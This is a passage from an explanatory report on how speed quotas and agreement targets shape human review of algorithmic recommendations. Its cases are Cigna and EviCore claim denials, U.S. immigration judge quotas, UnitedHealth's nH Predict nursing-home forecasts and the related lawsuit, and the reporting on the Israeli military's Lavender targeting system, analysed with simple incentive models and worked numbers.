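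Day and another former medical director, who spoke anonymously, said the nurse had already written the text of the denial, and the doctor only had to paste it and move on. They said people inside Cigna called this "click and close". Cigna said it had never heard the term, would not tolerate the behaviour and did not allow its doctors to "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation.

If the former doctors are right about the pasted text, a time quota favours whatever the nurse recommended, because accepting a recommendation with its text ready to paste is quicker than finding a reason to reject it. In Day's queue the recommendation was often a denial. With a queue of recommended approvals, the same quota would make doctors approve too much. Cigna is right that nothing is quicker than approving everything, but that isn't a realistic option, since a doctor who approved every case that nurses had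 marked for denial would presumably soon have to explain this to a manager. Cigna could help settle the matter by publishing average handle times for approvals and denials separately.

### Why rewarding speed can cost accuracy

Cigna could count Day's cases easily, but counting her correct decisions would have meant checking them. The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer can measure only some of an employee's duties. One of its examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics fear that teachers will then drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

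In their model, an employee divides attention between two tasks. Let t₁ be the attention that goes to a task nobody can measure, such as getting decisions right, and t₂ the attention that goes to a measurable one, such as finishing cases. The employee cares only about the total, t₁ + t₂, and works willingly up to some limit without extra pay. Pay is

αx + β

where β is a fixed salary, x is the measured result of the second task and α is the bonus rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus rate is zero. With any positive α, an hour on the measured task pays better than an hour on the other one, so the employee moves all attention to it. On a fixed salary, the employee has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the employer asks.

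A simplified example shows why. A hypothetical reviewer works eight hours a day. Signing a recommendation takes two minutes, and checking it properly takes another six. One recommendation in ten is wrong, and a proper check always finds the mistake. The employer gains $10 from each finished case, loses $200 on each wrong decision, and is considering paying the reviewer a bonus of $1 per case.

| Per day | Checks every case | Checks none |
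|---|---|---|
| Cases finished | 60 | 240 |
| Wrong decisions | 0 | 24 |
| Employer's result before bonus | $600 gain | $2,400 loss |
| Reviewer's bonus | $60 | $240 |

Without the bonus, the reviewer can check every case and earn the same as if they skipped the checks. The bonus gives the reviewer an extra $180 a day for skipping them, which leaves the employer $3,180 worse off. A larger bonus for speed would only make skipping the checks more tempting.

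That result assumes the employer bears the whole loss. If the insurer bears only $50 of each $200 loss and patients bear the rest, the reviewer who checks nothing earns the insurer $1,200 a day before the bonus, twice as much as the careful reviewer does.

The model fits real doctors less well. Its employee would switch entirely to the measured task for a dollar, whereas Day had a financial reason to hurry and didn't. In a more general version of the model, where attention moves less freely between tasks, some reward for the measured task can make sense. Day's improvement plan also set a threshold instead of a bonus per case. A doctor who has reached 70% can spend any remaining time on accuracy without breaching the plan, although the manager's email suggests that more volume could still raise pay.

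An employer can reduce the problem by measuring quality as well. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that manufacturers who pay workers by the piece often monitor the quality of the work carefully. An insurer could partly measure quality by the results of appeals, which Day asked for. An employer can also split the job. In the model, it is best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the tasks that are harder to measure to someone else. For example, one person could clear duplicate bills under a speed target while another, on a plain salary, decided medical necessity.

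### Sending more cases to review

A company can also pressure reviewers by changing how many cases reach them. EviCore, which Cigna has owned since 2018, handles prior authorization for more than 100 insurers, and about 100 million people have plans that use it. Its algorithm, which some insiders called "the dial", estimates the chance that a request deserves approval and can approve it automatically, but cannot refuse it. Requests that score below a threshold go to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can issue a final denial.

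Five former employees told ProPublica and The Capitol Forum that EviCore could adjust this threshold. To get more denials, it could send to review every request with less than a 95% chance of approval. To get fewer, it could lower the threshold to 75% or below.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 requests score above 95%, 300 score between 75% and 95%, and 100 score lower. Raising the threshold from 75% to 95% increases reviews from 100 to 400. If the middle group has an average approval chance of 85%, reviewers will refuse about 45 requests that the algorithm would have approved under the lower threshold. Denials rise even though the medical guidelines are the same and no reviewer has become stricter.

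At four minutes each, the extra reviews also increase the work from less than seven hours to almost 27. If the company doesn't add reviewers, each case gets one minute. It is not clear from the reporting whether EviCore added staff when it raised the threshold. Gail Miller, a specialist in high-risk pregnancies, became a reviewer at EviCore in 2018 and quit after nine months. Her quota was at least 15 cases an hour, often outside her specialty. That is one every four minutes, the same as Cigna's later allotment for a prior authorization.

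EviCore's algorithm could only approve requests, so refusals came only after people looked at the case. Some of those refusals were no doubt right, since doctors do order tests and treatments that patients don't need. More troublingly, the former employees said that EviCore tightened the threshold when it had not saved its clients enough money, and relaxed it when doctors or employers complained. Neither reason has anything to do with whether a particular patient needs a scan. Under some contracts, EviCore also keeps part or all of the difference if spending on a service stays below an agreed sum.

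Cigna, responding for EviCore, said it used algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and to reduce paperwork for doctors. It added that the teams who develop the algorithms and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers. This may keep salespeople from influencing a reviewer's decision on a patient, but it doesn't stop another team from lengthening the reviewer's queue. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told the reporters that changing the number of manual reviews did not appear to violate any standard. He was more concerned that a company with such contracts might not judge requests objectively.

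### The 700-case target for immigration judges

Cigna's targets became known through leaked spreadsheets, but the quota for immigration judges, one of the best-known in American government, is a public document. These judges decide whether people may stay in the United States. They work for the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), part of the Justice Department, and do not have the lifetime tenure of federal judges. They hear cases themselves instead of signing off on software's proposals, but their quota worked much like Cigna's.

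Under EOIR's *Immigration Judge Performance Metrics* (2018), a judge had to complete 700 cases a year for a satisfactory rating, and fewer than 560 was unsatisfactory. EOIR promised each judge a dashboard to track their results. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that the judges' union called the quota "unprecedented" and warned that it could undermine judges' independence.

Unlike Day's score, the judges' rating included a measure of quality. To be rated satisfactory, a judge had to keep the *remand* rate, the share of decisions sent back by higher bodies, below 15%. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, this penalizes the judge for hasty decisions, but only if someone appeals, because an unchallenged error doesn't change the rate.

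The quota took effect on 1 October 2018, and the Biden administration revoked it on 19 October 2021, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Under the second Trump administration, *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures* (Owen, 2025), a memo by EOIR's acting director, set targets for whole courts instead, such as completing 95% of most new cases within a year if the person is not in detention. Owen wrote that EOIR was not reinstating individual measures "at the present time".

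The one-year target covers only cases filed, reopened or sent back after the memo. This weakens the argument of AILA, the immigration lawyers' association, that the target was mathematically impossible because pending cases had already waited 636 days on average. But the new cases still compete with the backlog for the same judges' time.

Owen also argued that the critics of the old quota had turned out to be wrong. In the 2024 fiscal year, judges had no individual target and completed an average of about 958 cases each. This is good evidence that judges can complete 700 cases a year, but it is little evidence of how well they decide them.

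The pace has since risen. Immigration courts completed nearly 974,000 cases in the 2026 fiscal year, a record, according to EOIR (2026). EOIR's *Immigration Judge (IJ) Hiring* (2026) lists 753 permanent and 36 temporary judges at the end of that year. That is roughly 1,230 cases per judge, and the true average was probably higher because EOIR started the year with far fewer judges. A judge who works 2,000 hours a year has almost three hours per case at 700 cases and a little over an hour and a half at 1,230.

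Some of the hearings behind those averages are very short. *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders*, an Associated Press report (Gonzalez and Mayes-Osterman, 2026), describes days on which a single judge has more than 50 cases. A judge in Harlingen, Texas, had about 90, and most lasted less than five minutes. One in Utah had 159. These were "master" hearings, which usually deal with preliminary matters, but a judge can order someone deported for failing to appear. The share of people who missed their hearings rose from about 20% in January 2025 to 40% in June 2026, as the courts gave them less notice. EOIR counts any order of removal as a completed case, so ordering an absent person deported counts as much as ruling on an asylum claim after a full hearing.

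The Justice Department says that judges are adjusting their schedules to resolve cases faster while still handling them fairly, and that delays hurt immigrants with valid claims. In May 2026, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the department would look for replacements for judges who delayed cases inappropriately or had "unacceptable" backlogs, according to Newsday (2026). He did not say how many cases a judge would have to resolve to avoid being replaced.

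## Targets for agreeing with a forecast: UnitedHealth's nH Predict

An agreement target limits how often a reviewer can disagree with the software, however long they spend on a case. The best-documented example comes from UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool named nH Predict to forecast how long patients will stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. In 2023, naviHealth expected staff to keep their patients' stays within 1% of the forecast.

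Most of what is known about this target comes from Ross and Herman (2023), in *Finalist*, the Pulitzer Prizes' collection of their articles for the health news site STAT. The reporters obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees, most of whom spoke anonymously.

### What the tool forecasts

When a patient arrives at a nursing home, a naviHealth care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. nH Predict then finds similar people in a database of 6 million past patients. From their records it estimates how many hours of therapy the new patient will need, how many days they will stay and what help they will need at home. It took minutes to estimate a 17-day stay for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure,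 kidney disease and diabetes.

Medicare pays for a nursing home if, among other conditions, the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that in practice only such a facility can provide. But nH Predict bases its forecast on how long similar patients stayed, and they may have left for reasons other than no longer needing that care. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that some patients leave because they can't pay or have poor insurance. If the database includes stays that insurers cut short, the tool will forecast short stays for the next patients too.

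A forecast that is right on average can still be a week off for many individuals. naviHealth could not point STAT to any peer-reviewed study of the tool's accuracy. It said it had built the database over many years from providers' reports on patients' care and outcomes.

### Who acts on the forecast and who signs

UnitedHealth Group described its process in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing with sworn statements from company managers. About 1,500 care coordinators follow patients during their stay, and another 460 clinicians handle requests for admission. They may approve care, but only the roughly 122 medical directors can sign a denial.

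For a patient already in a nursing home, the process works as follows:

1. The care coordinator runs nH Predict and gets an estimated length of stay.
2. The coordinator uses the estimate to help set a date for checking whether the patient still qualifies.
3. For that check, the coordinator collects the patient's records, then either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director.
4. The medical director approves more days or signs a denial.
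5. A patient who receives a denial can appeal to an outside contractor that works for Medicare.

In principle, this protects patients well, because a nurse can extend a stay without a doctor but needs one to end it. The protection weakens if the nurse has a reason not to extend. naviHealth applied its agreement target to the coordinators, who don't sign denials.

Until 8 November 2023, front-line staff could not approve most admission requests from people who lived permanently in nursing homes and had to send them to a medical director. A current and a former employee told STAT that the doctors almost always refused these requests. naviHealth rejected this description and said that the cases were complex enough to need a doctor, but also said it did not know its denial rates.

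### A margin of 3%, then 1%

In 2022, naviHealth's target for coordinators was to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the days nH Predict forecast. In 2023, the company narrowed the margin to less than 1%. The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group. If the tool forecast a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them. Short stays counted toward the total, so a patient who soon went back to hospital freed up days for the others.

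LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other care providers, told the Senate about a patient whose case shows how an agreement target differs from a time quota. nH Predict had forecast a stay of 13.2 days, but the patient's prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days past that. A coordinator with four minutes for the file might overlook the prescription, while one with an agreement target could read it, understand that the forecast was wrong and still hesitate to say so. If the average forecast is 17 days, those 16 extra days use up the whole 1% margin for 94 patients. Under the 3% target, they would have used up the margin for 31. One coordinator told STAT about having 27 patients at a time, and 40 in one recent week.

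The target is less harsh if other patients leave early. If the forecasts are right on average, the long and short stays should mostly cancel out, though not exactly. Suppose a coordinator has 600 patients a year, each with a forecast of 17 days. Their actual needs vary independently, with a standard deviation of eight days, and the coordinator approves exactly the days each patient needs. The standard deviation of the total is 8 × √600, or about 196 days.

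| | 3% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| Days allowed above the forecast total of 10,200 | 306 | 102 |
| Chance of missing the target if forecasts are right on average | 6% | 30% |
| Chance of missing it if patients need one day more on average | 93% | over 99% |

With the narrower margin, a coordinator who made no mistakes would still miss the target by chance in almost one year out of three. If the tool underestimated stays by one day, the coordinator could hardly ever meet the target without ending some stays too early.

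naviHealth told STAT that the 1% target was based on company-wide data, where luck matters much less, and was only one of several measures of performance. If a coordinator missed it, supervisors would look at the reasons, and they would not apply it to any individual patient. But the target was also in the written 2023 goals of one coordinator, and an internal presentation tracked a larger group against it month by month.

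Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a coordinator in Georgia, said supervisors held her personally to the 3% target and then to the 1% target. naviHealth fired her in the spring of 2023. She said the reasons were missed performance goals, including the one for length of stay, and late paperwork, which she blamed on her number of patients. Her dismissal is evidence that missing the target could contribute to a coordinator's firing, but not that it was enough by itself.

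One of Lynch's patients, a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery, could not yet climb the stairs at home when his forecast discharge date arrived. A manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to "butt bump" up and down them. Lynch was appalled, but she said Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay. The pressure to keep to the date may have led to a decision that was correct under those rules.

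Appeals made the target harder to meet because they typically added several days to a stay, though an appeal may also be a sign that the forecast was too short. Lynch said her supervisor complained, "Your appeals are high," and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. naviHealth said it asked such questions to improve its service.

### Whether the doctors decided for themselves

UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a guide to help families and care staff plan for a patient's needs. In 2023, it told STAT that medical directors make adverse decisions "based on Medicare coverage criteria, not a tool or a performance goal". If the directors read each file and apply those criteria, they should catch many of the cases that a coordinator referred only to meet the target. They can't catch every such case, because the coordinator may not have recorded all the help a patient needs.

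Some evidence suggests that at least one medical director did not read everything. In 2021, coordinators in at least two states complained in internal messages that doctors were ending payment for very sick patients whom the coordinators had marked as not ready to leave. At least two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that the doctor involved "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trains its medical directors to read all the documents.

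Doctors also appear to have seen the forecasts. In 2019, a naviHealth medical director cited an estimate of 16.6 days when asserting that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, no longer qualified for a nursing home. Walter could not dress or use the bathroom without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". But Walter was not insured by UnitedHealth, which did not yet own naviHealth.

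The sworn statement of Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, covers UnitedHealth's own patients. In one paragraph, she says that between 2019 and May 2023, staff who referred a request for nursing home admission to a medical director also ran an nH Predict report. UnitedHealth Group's lawyers cite that paragraph for their claim that medical directors "have never relied on nH Predict" in such reviews, but the claim does not appear there. Druga does swear elsewhere in the statement that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care. A medical director could have the report available without relying on it, but a doctor who has seen the forecast may find it hard to ignore.

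The forecast can also affect the outcome by influencing when reviews take place. Former employees said naviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the forecast day, but UnitedHealth says coordinators make the final decision on the schedule. Winning an appeal did not end the reviews. One former coordinator said a supervisor told her to request new records immediately after a patient won so that the next review could begin. If each review independently had a 10% chance of wrongly ending payment, the chance of this happening at least once in four reviews would be 34%.

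Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022 and lost a third a few days later. He went home with a fever and was soon back in hospital with bacterial meningitis. naviHealth declined to discuss his care but said that, in general, repeated denials can happen because an obstacle to going home, such as a missing wheelchair ramp, has been resolved, or because naviHealth disagrees with the contractor that decided the appeal.

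### Denial rates at UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS

In October 2024, the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, chaired by Richard Blumenthal, published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report containing figures that insurers do not normally disclose. It draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance arm), Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. Together, the three companies cover nearly 60% of people in Medicare Advantage.

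The figures concern prior authorization for *post-acute care*, which patients receive after a hospital stay, in nursing homes, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of these requests in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Over the same period, its refusal rate for nursing homes alone rose ninefold, while its rate for all types of care hardly changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%.

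naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, so the timing fits the suspicion that its methods caused the increase. But these figures count refused admissions, whereas the agreement target concerned how long people stayed. They also include rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, for which UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict. The rise for nursing homes is more telling, because staff did run the tool when referring those requests to doctors. The subcommittee's staff did not claim to know the cause. They called the data troubling whether the decisions came from predictive technology or human discretion.

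UnitedHealthcare was automating other parts of the process at the same time. In early 2021, it tested a model that approved some requests automatically and set others aside for staff. According to an internal committee's minutes, the test produced "faster handle times" and more denials, which the committee attributed to "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". That explanation may be correct, but reviewers could also have denied more requests in less time because they checked less carefully. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later. In April 2021, it approved another tool that cut six to ten minutes from the average review, although a doctor or nurse still had to verify the main evidence.

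In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group looked at using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct bad denials before sending them, or to identify the ones nobody would challenge. The report does not establish which use the group intended.

Refusals can rise without an agreement target, as they did at the other two insurers. In 2022, Humana's refusal rate for post-acute care was more than 16 times its refusal rate for all requests. Its refusals for long-term acute care hospitals, the most expensive type, rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions on how to assess such requests. The subcommittee found no evidence of how far Humana used automation to refuse care.

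CVS's refusal rate stayed fairly stable, but the company required prior authorization for 57.5% more post-acute requests while its membership grew by about 40%. CVS also tested a model built to approve as many hospital admissions as possible, and found that the model threatened profits by approving cases the company thought it should refuse. In April 2021, CVS began using artificial intelligence to reduce spending on nursing homes. It first expected to save about $4 million a year, but within seven months it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years.

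Senator Richard Blumenthal and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley have since demanded more records from the same three companies, following newer reports by the health department's inspector general, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Blumenthal's office.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

On 14 November 2023, the day STAT reported the 1% target, the estates of two patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2023) accuses the company of using artificial intelligence "in place of real medical professionals" to deny care. An amended version, *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2024), has eight plaintiffs, including Lokken's estate but not Tetzloff's. Their lawyers allege in *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production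 of Documents* (2026) that UnitedHealth stopped paying for seven of the eight patients after stays of about 8 to 19 days and refused the other any post-acute care. They also allege that the company disciplined or fired employees who deviated from the tool's recommendations.

Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims on 13 February 2025. They relied on state law, which the federal Medicare Act overrides on many questions about Medicare benefits. The two surviving claims are that UnitedHealth broke its contracts with members and that it violated the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten duty not to deprive the other side of what a contract promises. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and Tunheim could examine whether the company had done this without deciding what Medicare should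 have covered. The patients suing Cigna over PXDX also kept a claim based on a promise about who decides.

The two sides then fought over evidence. UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March. She granted some of the plaintiffs' requests and refused others:

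| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Documents on its workings, its goals and whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, and its developers' names | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Staff | Documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
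| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth for post-acute care and the savings expected | The value, revenue and profits of its businesses in general |
| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and documents on government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Facilities | Policies for nursing homes since January 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals |

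The plaintiffs can therefore find out how UnitedHealth enforced the agreement target and whether medical directors had one too. Without the data and code, they will struggle to test the forecasts. They may not need to, since UnitedHealth could have broken its promise about who decides even if the forecasts were accurate.

The most recent dispute is over damages, which the plaintiffs want to measure partly by how much they say they overpaid for their plans. In *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on 10 August, UnitedHealth Group asked to add the filed rate doctrine as a defence. The doctrine stops people from using such lawsuits to challenge rates that a regulator has approved. The company said the plaintiffs had revealed only in April that they were challenging rates approved by Medicare.

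The plaintiffs replied on 17 August, in their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), that they had alleged overpayment since 2023 and that the deadline for changes had passed more than a year earlier. Elkins had not yet ruled. Almost three years into the case, lawyers had not deposed any fact witnesses, and the plaintiffs had not yet asked the court to let them represent a class of patients.

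Humana, which has used naviHealth since 2017, faces a similar lawsuit, Barrows v. Humana, filed in federal court in Kentucky on 12 December 2023. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker listed the case as still in briefing at some point after Tunheim's 2025 ruling. STAT reported that Humana responded to the lawsuit by saying it uses "augmented intelligence" to approve requests faster and that only physicians deny them.

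### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The Lokken lawsuit is best known for the allegation that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, which people sometimes quote as nH Predict's error rate. In January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers put the reversal rate for prior authorization denials at "over 80%". According to Cathy McMorris Rodgers's letter to Cigna, about 80% of appeals in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans also succeeded. A reversal rate covers only the denials that patients appealed, usually a small minority.

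Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100, and 90 of those appeals succeed. Assume for now that every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. If a is the share of denials appealed and r is the reversal rate, the share of all denials that are wrong lies between

a × r and a × r + (1 − a)

Here that means anywhere from 9% to 99%, depending on how many of the 900 denials that nobody appealed were wrong. The following table shows three possibilities, all with the same 100 appeals and 90 reversals.

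| Wrong denials out of 1,000 | Share of wrong denials appealed | Share of correct denials appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 69% | 1.1% |
| 500 | 18% | 2% |
| 900 | 10% | 10% |

The error rate would be 90% only if people with hopeless cases appealed as often as people with strong ones, which is unlikely if people mostly appeal when they expect to win.

The first row uses a real estimate. According to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the health department's inspector general reported in 2022 on a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019, and found that 13% should have been approved under Medicare's rules. The inspectors sampled denials in general, so the estimate does not depend on who chose to appeal. But it covers many insurers and types of care, and the inspectors found that post-acute care was among the areas where wrongful denials were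 most likely. The true figure for UnitedHealth's nursing home denials could therefore be well above 13%.

The reversal rate also suggests that the error rate was above 13%. People with wrong denials would have to be about 60 times as likely to appeal as people with correct ones for a 13% error rate to produce a 90% reversal rate. If appeals also overturned half of the correct denials, for example because a doctor sent in missing records, the ratio would still be about 27. Patients and doctors may not be that good at choosing which denials to appeal.

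Appeals can also miss errors. Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member with a broken leg, could not put weight on it when the company stopped paying for her nursing home in August 2020. She lost two appeals before a judge ruled that UnitedHealthcare should pay for her whole stay. Counting only the first two appeals would make her denial look correct. Counting reversals can also make appeals look more helpful to a patient than they were. Two of the three denials Gary Bent received were reversed, but he still had to leave.

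Even a reliable error rate for denials would not show how often the forecasts are wrong, because many patients presumably go home on or before the forecast date without a denial, and nobody appeals a forecast that is too long.

Independent doctors could estimate how many denials are wrong by applying Medicare's criteria to a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. UnitedHealth says it offered the plaintiffs the records of a random sample of class members and never got a reply. Since the remaining claims are about who made the decisions, the case could end without anyone working out how many denials were wrong.

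## Approving military targets in seconds: the reporting on Lavender

Unlike the lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth, the best-known military case has produced very few sworn statements or internal documents. Most of what the public knows about it comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published his investigation, *‘Lavender’*, on 3 April 2024. All six had served in the war in Gaza that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. They said the army had used an AI system named Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers approved them for bombing with almost no review. The Israeli military denies this.

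The Guardian ran a parallel report the same day, *‘The machine did it coldly’* (McKernan and Davies, 2024). According to its text, which Ednews republished, the same six officers had given their testimony to Abraham, so the report is not a second confirmation.

### From a score to a strike

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Intelligence staff first had to gather evidence of the person's rank, find the address and establish when the person was there. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as such a target. It had not routinely tracked the junior ones, so it turned to software to find them. As the officers described it, the process worked like this:

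1. Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The score depends on how closely surveillance data about the person resembles data about known members.
2. The army sets a cut-off, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target. At its peak, the list had about 37,000 names, most of them supposedly junior members.
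3. An officer checks that the person is male, for instance by listening to a recording of their voice.
4. Tracking software, including a program named "Where's Daddy?", alerts an officer when the person appears to have come home.
5. Another program estimates how many civilians are in the house, and officers compare the estimate with a fixed limit.
6. The air force bombs the house, usually with an unguided bomb if the target is junior.

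For the first two weeks or so of the war, Lavender was only an aid. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that about 90% were marked correctly. After that, the army let officers adopt the list without asking why the software had marked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said officers had made fuller checks at first but later checked only each person's sex. B. spent about 20 seconds on each person and reported having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

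Some of the officers thought this was defensible. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another said verification was worth the time only for senior commanders, and that in wartime an army has to accept the software's margin of error for the rest.

### Pressure to find more targets

Cigna's doctors worked quickly because reviewing cheap claims properly would have cost more than it saved. Cost mattered to the Israeli army too, since the officers said it saved its expensive bombs for important people. But they mostly described pressure to keep up the pace of attacks. "We were constantly being pressured: 'Bring us more targets,'" B. said. On days when too few people were above the cut-off, the army used a lower one. Another officer once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had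 fallen.

In a book published under a pen name in 2021, before the war, the head of Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit, called people a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. The book proposed a machine that could produce tens of thousands of targets, although people would still decide whether to attack them.

Lowering the cut-off also makes the 90% figure unreliable. Suppose one setting produces 20,000 names, and 10% are wrong. The army then lowers the cut-off and adds 10,000 people who resemble known militants less closely, and 40% of these are wrong. The list now has 6,000 wrong names out of 30,000, so its error rate has doubled to 20% with the same software. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began marking police officers and civil defence workers.

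### What a 20-second check can catch

Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. The table compares this with longer reviews by a hypothetical team of 100 officers, each working eight hours a day.

| Time per person | Total hours | Working days for 100 officers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | about ¼ |
| 10 minutes | 6,170 | 8 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 46 |
| 8 hours | 296,000 | 370 |

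A large intelligence service could have spent ten minutes reviewing each target, but it could not have bombed thousands of people in a few weeks if it had spent a full day on each, which is perhaps closer to the old procedure for senior commanders.

These totals are only illustrations. The 37,000 names were the list at its longest, and Abraham does not report how many of them officers checked. The 20 seconds are one officer's estimate of their own routine. That officer, B., also spoke of doing "dozens" of checks a day, and 60 checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes. Unless other duties filled the day, B. had time to look longer, but the protocol didn't require it.

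If 10% of the 37,000 were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who should not have been on it. That rate came from a sample. If the sample had 300 people, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, or between roughly 2,400 and 5,000 wrong names. The definition of a correct identification matters more than this sampling error. Abraham describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas" in one place, and elsewhere takes the 10% to be people outside its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample counted such people as correct, more than 10% of the list were not fighters.

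A check of sex could find few of these errors, however long it took. The army assumed that the military wings had no women in them, so a female voice meant that the software had probably made a mistake. But a wrongly listed man passes. Let w be the share of wrongly listed people who are women. The curve that Lijo borrowed from search theory then becomes

d(t) = w × (1 − exp(−t/κ))

and the detection rate can never exceed w. If women made up 5% of the 3,700 wrong names, a perfect check would remove 185 of them and leave 3,515. The error rate on the list would fall from 10% to about 9.5%, and giving the officer ten minutes instead of 20 seconds would not improve it.

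The real value of w is unknown, but B.'s account suggests that it was low. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". The check would catch a phone that had passed to the target's wife, but an officer could catch these other cases only by looking at the intelligence behind the name to establish whose voice it was.

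### Wrong names and permitted deaths

Being on the list did not mean being bombed. Nobody has published how many people on it the army attacked, and the officers' accounts don't establish the number. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only for the first week or two of the war and stopped mainly to save bombs. Others said that permission to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war, and one said that the tracking list grew to tens of thousands a few weeks after the initial targets were added. If E. is right, much of the bombing of junior suspects came before that permission.

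Better identification also would not have prevented most of the deaths the officers described. Two of them said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect, although B. said the limit fell to five for a time. One officer gave the example of a Hamas member at home with ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 100 such houses, everyone inside dies, and 10 of the targets are wrongly identified. A perfect identity check would save the 110 people in those ten houses, but the other 90 strikes would still kill 900 civilians and 90 militants. The limit on civilian deaths was a human policy, and +972 Magazine later published a commentary that emphasized such human choices more than the machine's role.

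The estimate of how many civilians were in a house was a weak check. According to the officers, the program took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If half had left, a house with ten residents counted as having five. But families often leave or stay together, so the house might hold ten people or none. If the limit was five civilians, officers could approve a strike on the house with all ten inside. One officer said the army had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

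Insurers learn of some mistakes through appeals, but an army has to find out for itself whether it bombed the wrong person. In previous wars, after a strike on a person, Israeli intelligence checked whether the strike had killed the target and how many civilians had died, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The officers said the army dropped this step for junior suspects to save time. It therefore had no routine way to find out whether the error rate in its original sample still held.

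### What the military says Lavender is

*Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (The Guardian, 2024) reproduces the military's full reply, which describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups. The military says the database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack, and that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike. It also "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. A few days later, a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information before operations (UPI, 2024).

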